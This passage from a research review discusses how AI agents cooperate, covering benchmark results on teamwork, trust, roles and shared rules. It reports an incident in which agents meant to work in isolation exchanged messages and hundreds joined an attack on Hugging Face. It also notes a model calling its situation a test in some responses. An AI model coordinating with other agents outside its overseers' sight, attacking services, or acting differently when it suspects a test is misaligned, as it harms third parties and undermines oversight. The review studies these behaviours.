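Perrault and Wilder warn that such behaviour changes easily with the task's wording and may not carry over to other settings. In the basic version, GLM 5.3 called the situation a test or simulation in 19% of its responses. The results are most useful as evidence against a general rule that identical weights produce loyalty, because the limits of that loyalty differed from model to model.

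METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged messages during a security evaluation in July, although they were meant to work in isolation. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The incident shows that AI agents can begin to coordinate in large numbers without a plan from their developers, but not why they did so. Perrault and Wilder note that some agents seemed to give up their own chance of success to help the group. These agents may have cared about the group or expected its success to serve their own goals. The agents were near-duplicates, so they may also have found it easy to anticipate each other.

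The contrast with CooperBench may come from the type of task. In CooperBench, two code changes must fit together, so one careless agent can ruin the result. An attack can succeed if any one of hundreds of agents finds a way in, and the others can ignore contributions that don't help. Groups of agents that do badly at close teamwork could therefore still be dangerous.

### What the tests show about the ingredients of cooperation

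The evidence is weakest for *joint goals*. An agent that gives credits to another may care what happens to the other agent without aiming to act together with it. In CooperBench, the agents could divide the two features differently, as partners with a joint goal might, but they rarely did.

Agents have trouble building *common ground*, even when they run on the same model. Sun and colleagues found that unsuccessful pairs stated facts that neither agent had been given, didn't ask for missing information, didn't combine what they knew, and accepted answers without checking them. Instructions aimed at these four mistakes recovered a substantial part of the lost performance, so the models had some ability they weren't using.

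An agent may trust its partner too much, believing the partner has added a check when it hasn't, or too little, disregarding a true report because it can't see the partner's work. Khatua and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to doubt claims they can't verify, which is sensible with strangers but unhelpful with a partner in a separate workspace. Agents did better when they gave details that reduced the need for trust, such as the exact lines they would edit.

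In CooperBench, division of labour worked best when both agents explicitly confirmed it. Agents rarely did this, but they did it without being told to. The Minecraft teams, by contrast, show that agents can easily assign roles even when there is no useful work to divide.

Relic provides the best evidence on *norms*. In 60 runs, agents proposed 497 rules, 280 of which came into lasting use. When the rules remained as text but the software no longer applied them, the share of requirements that teams fully met fell by about seven percentage points. Because the software normally applies the rules, agents don't have to bear the burden of policing each other, so the second-order free-rider problem hardly arises. But the agents had little reason to break the rules for their own gain, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would enforce a norm on each other at a loss to themselves.

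The rules also worked as an institution that one generation of agents could pass to the next. Du and colleagues gave them to new agents that had none of the earlier agents' memories and were working on a different product. Without the rules, the new agents' software behaved correctly in 25.4% of tests. This rose to 34.6% when the agents could read the rules, and to 41.2% when software also applied them.
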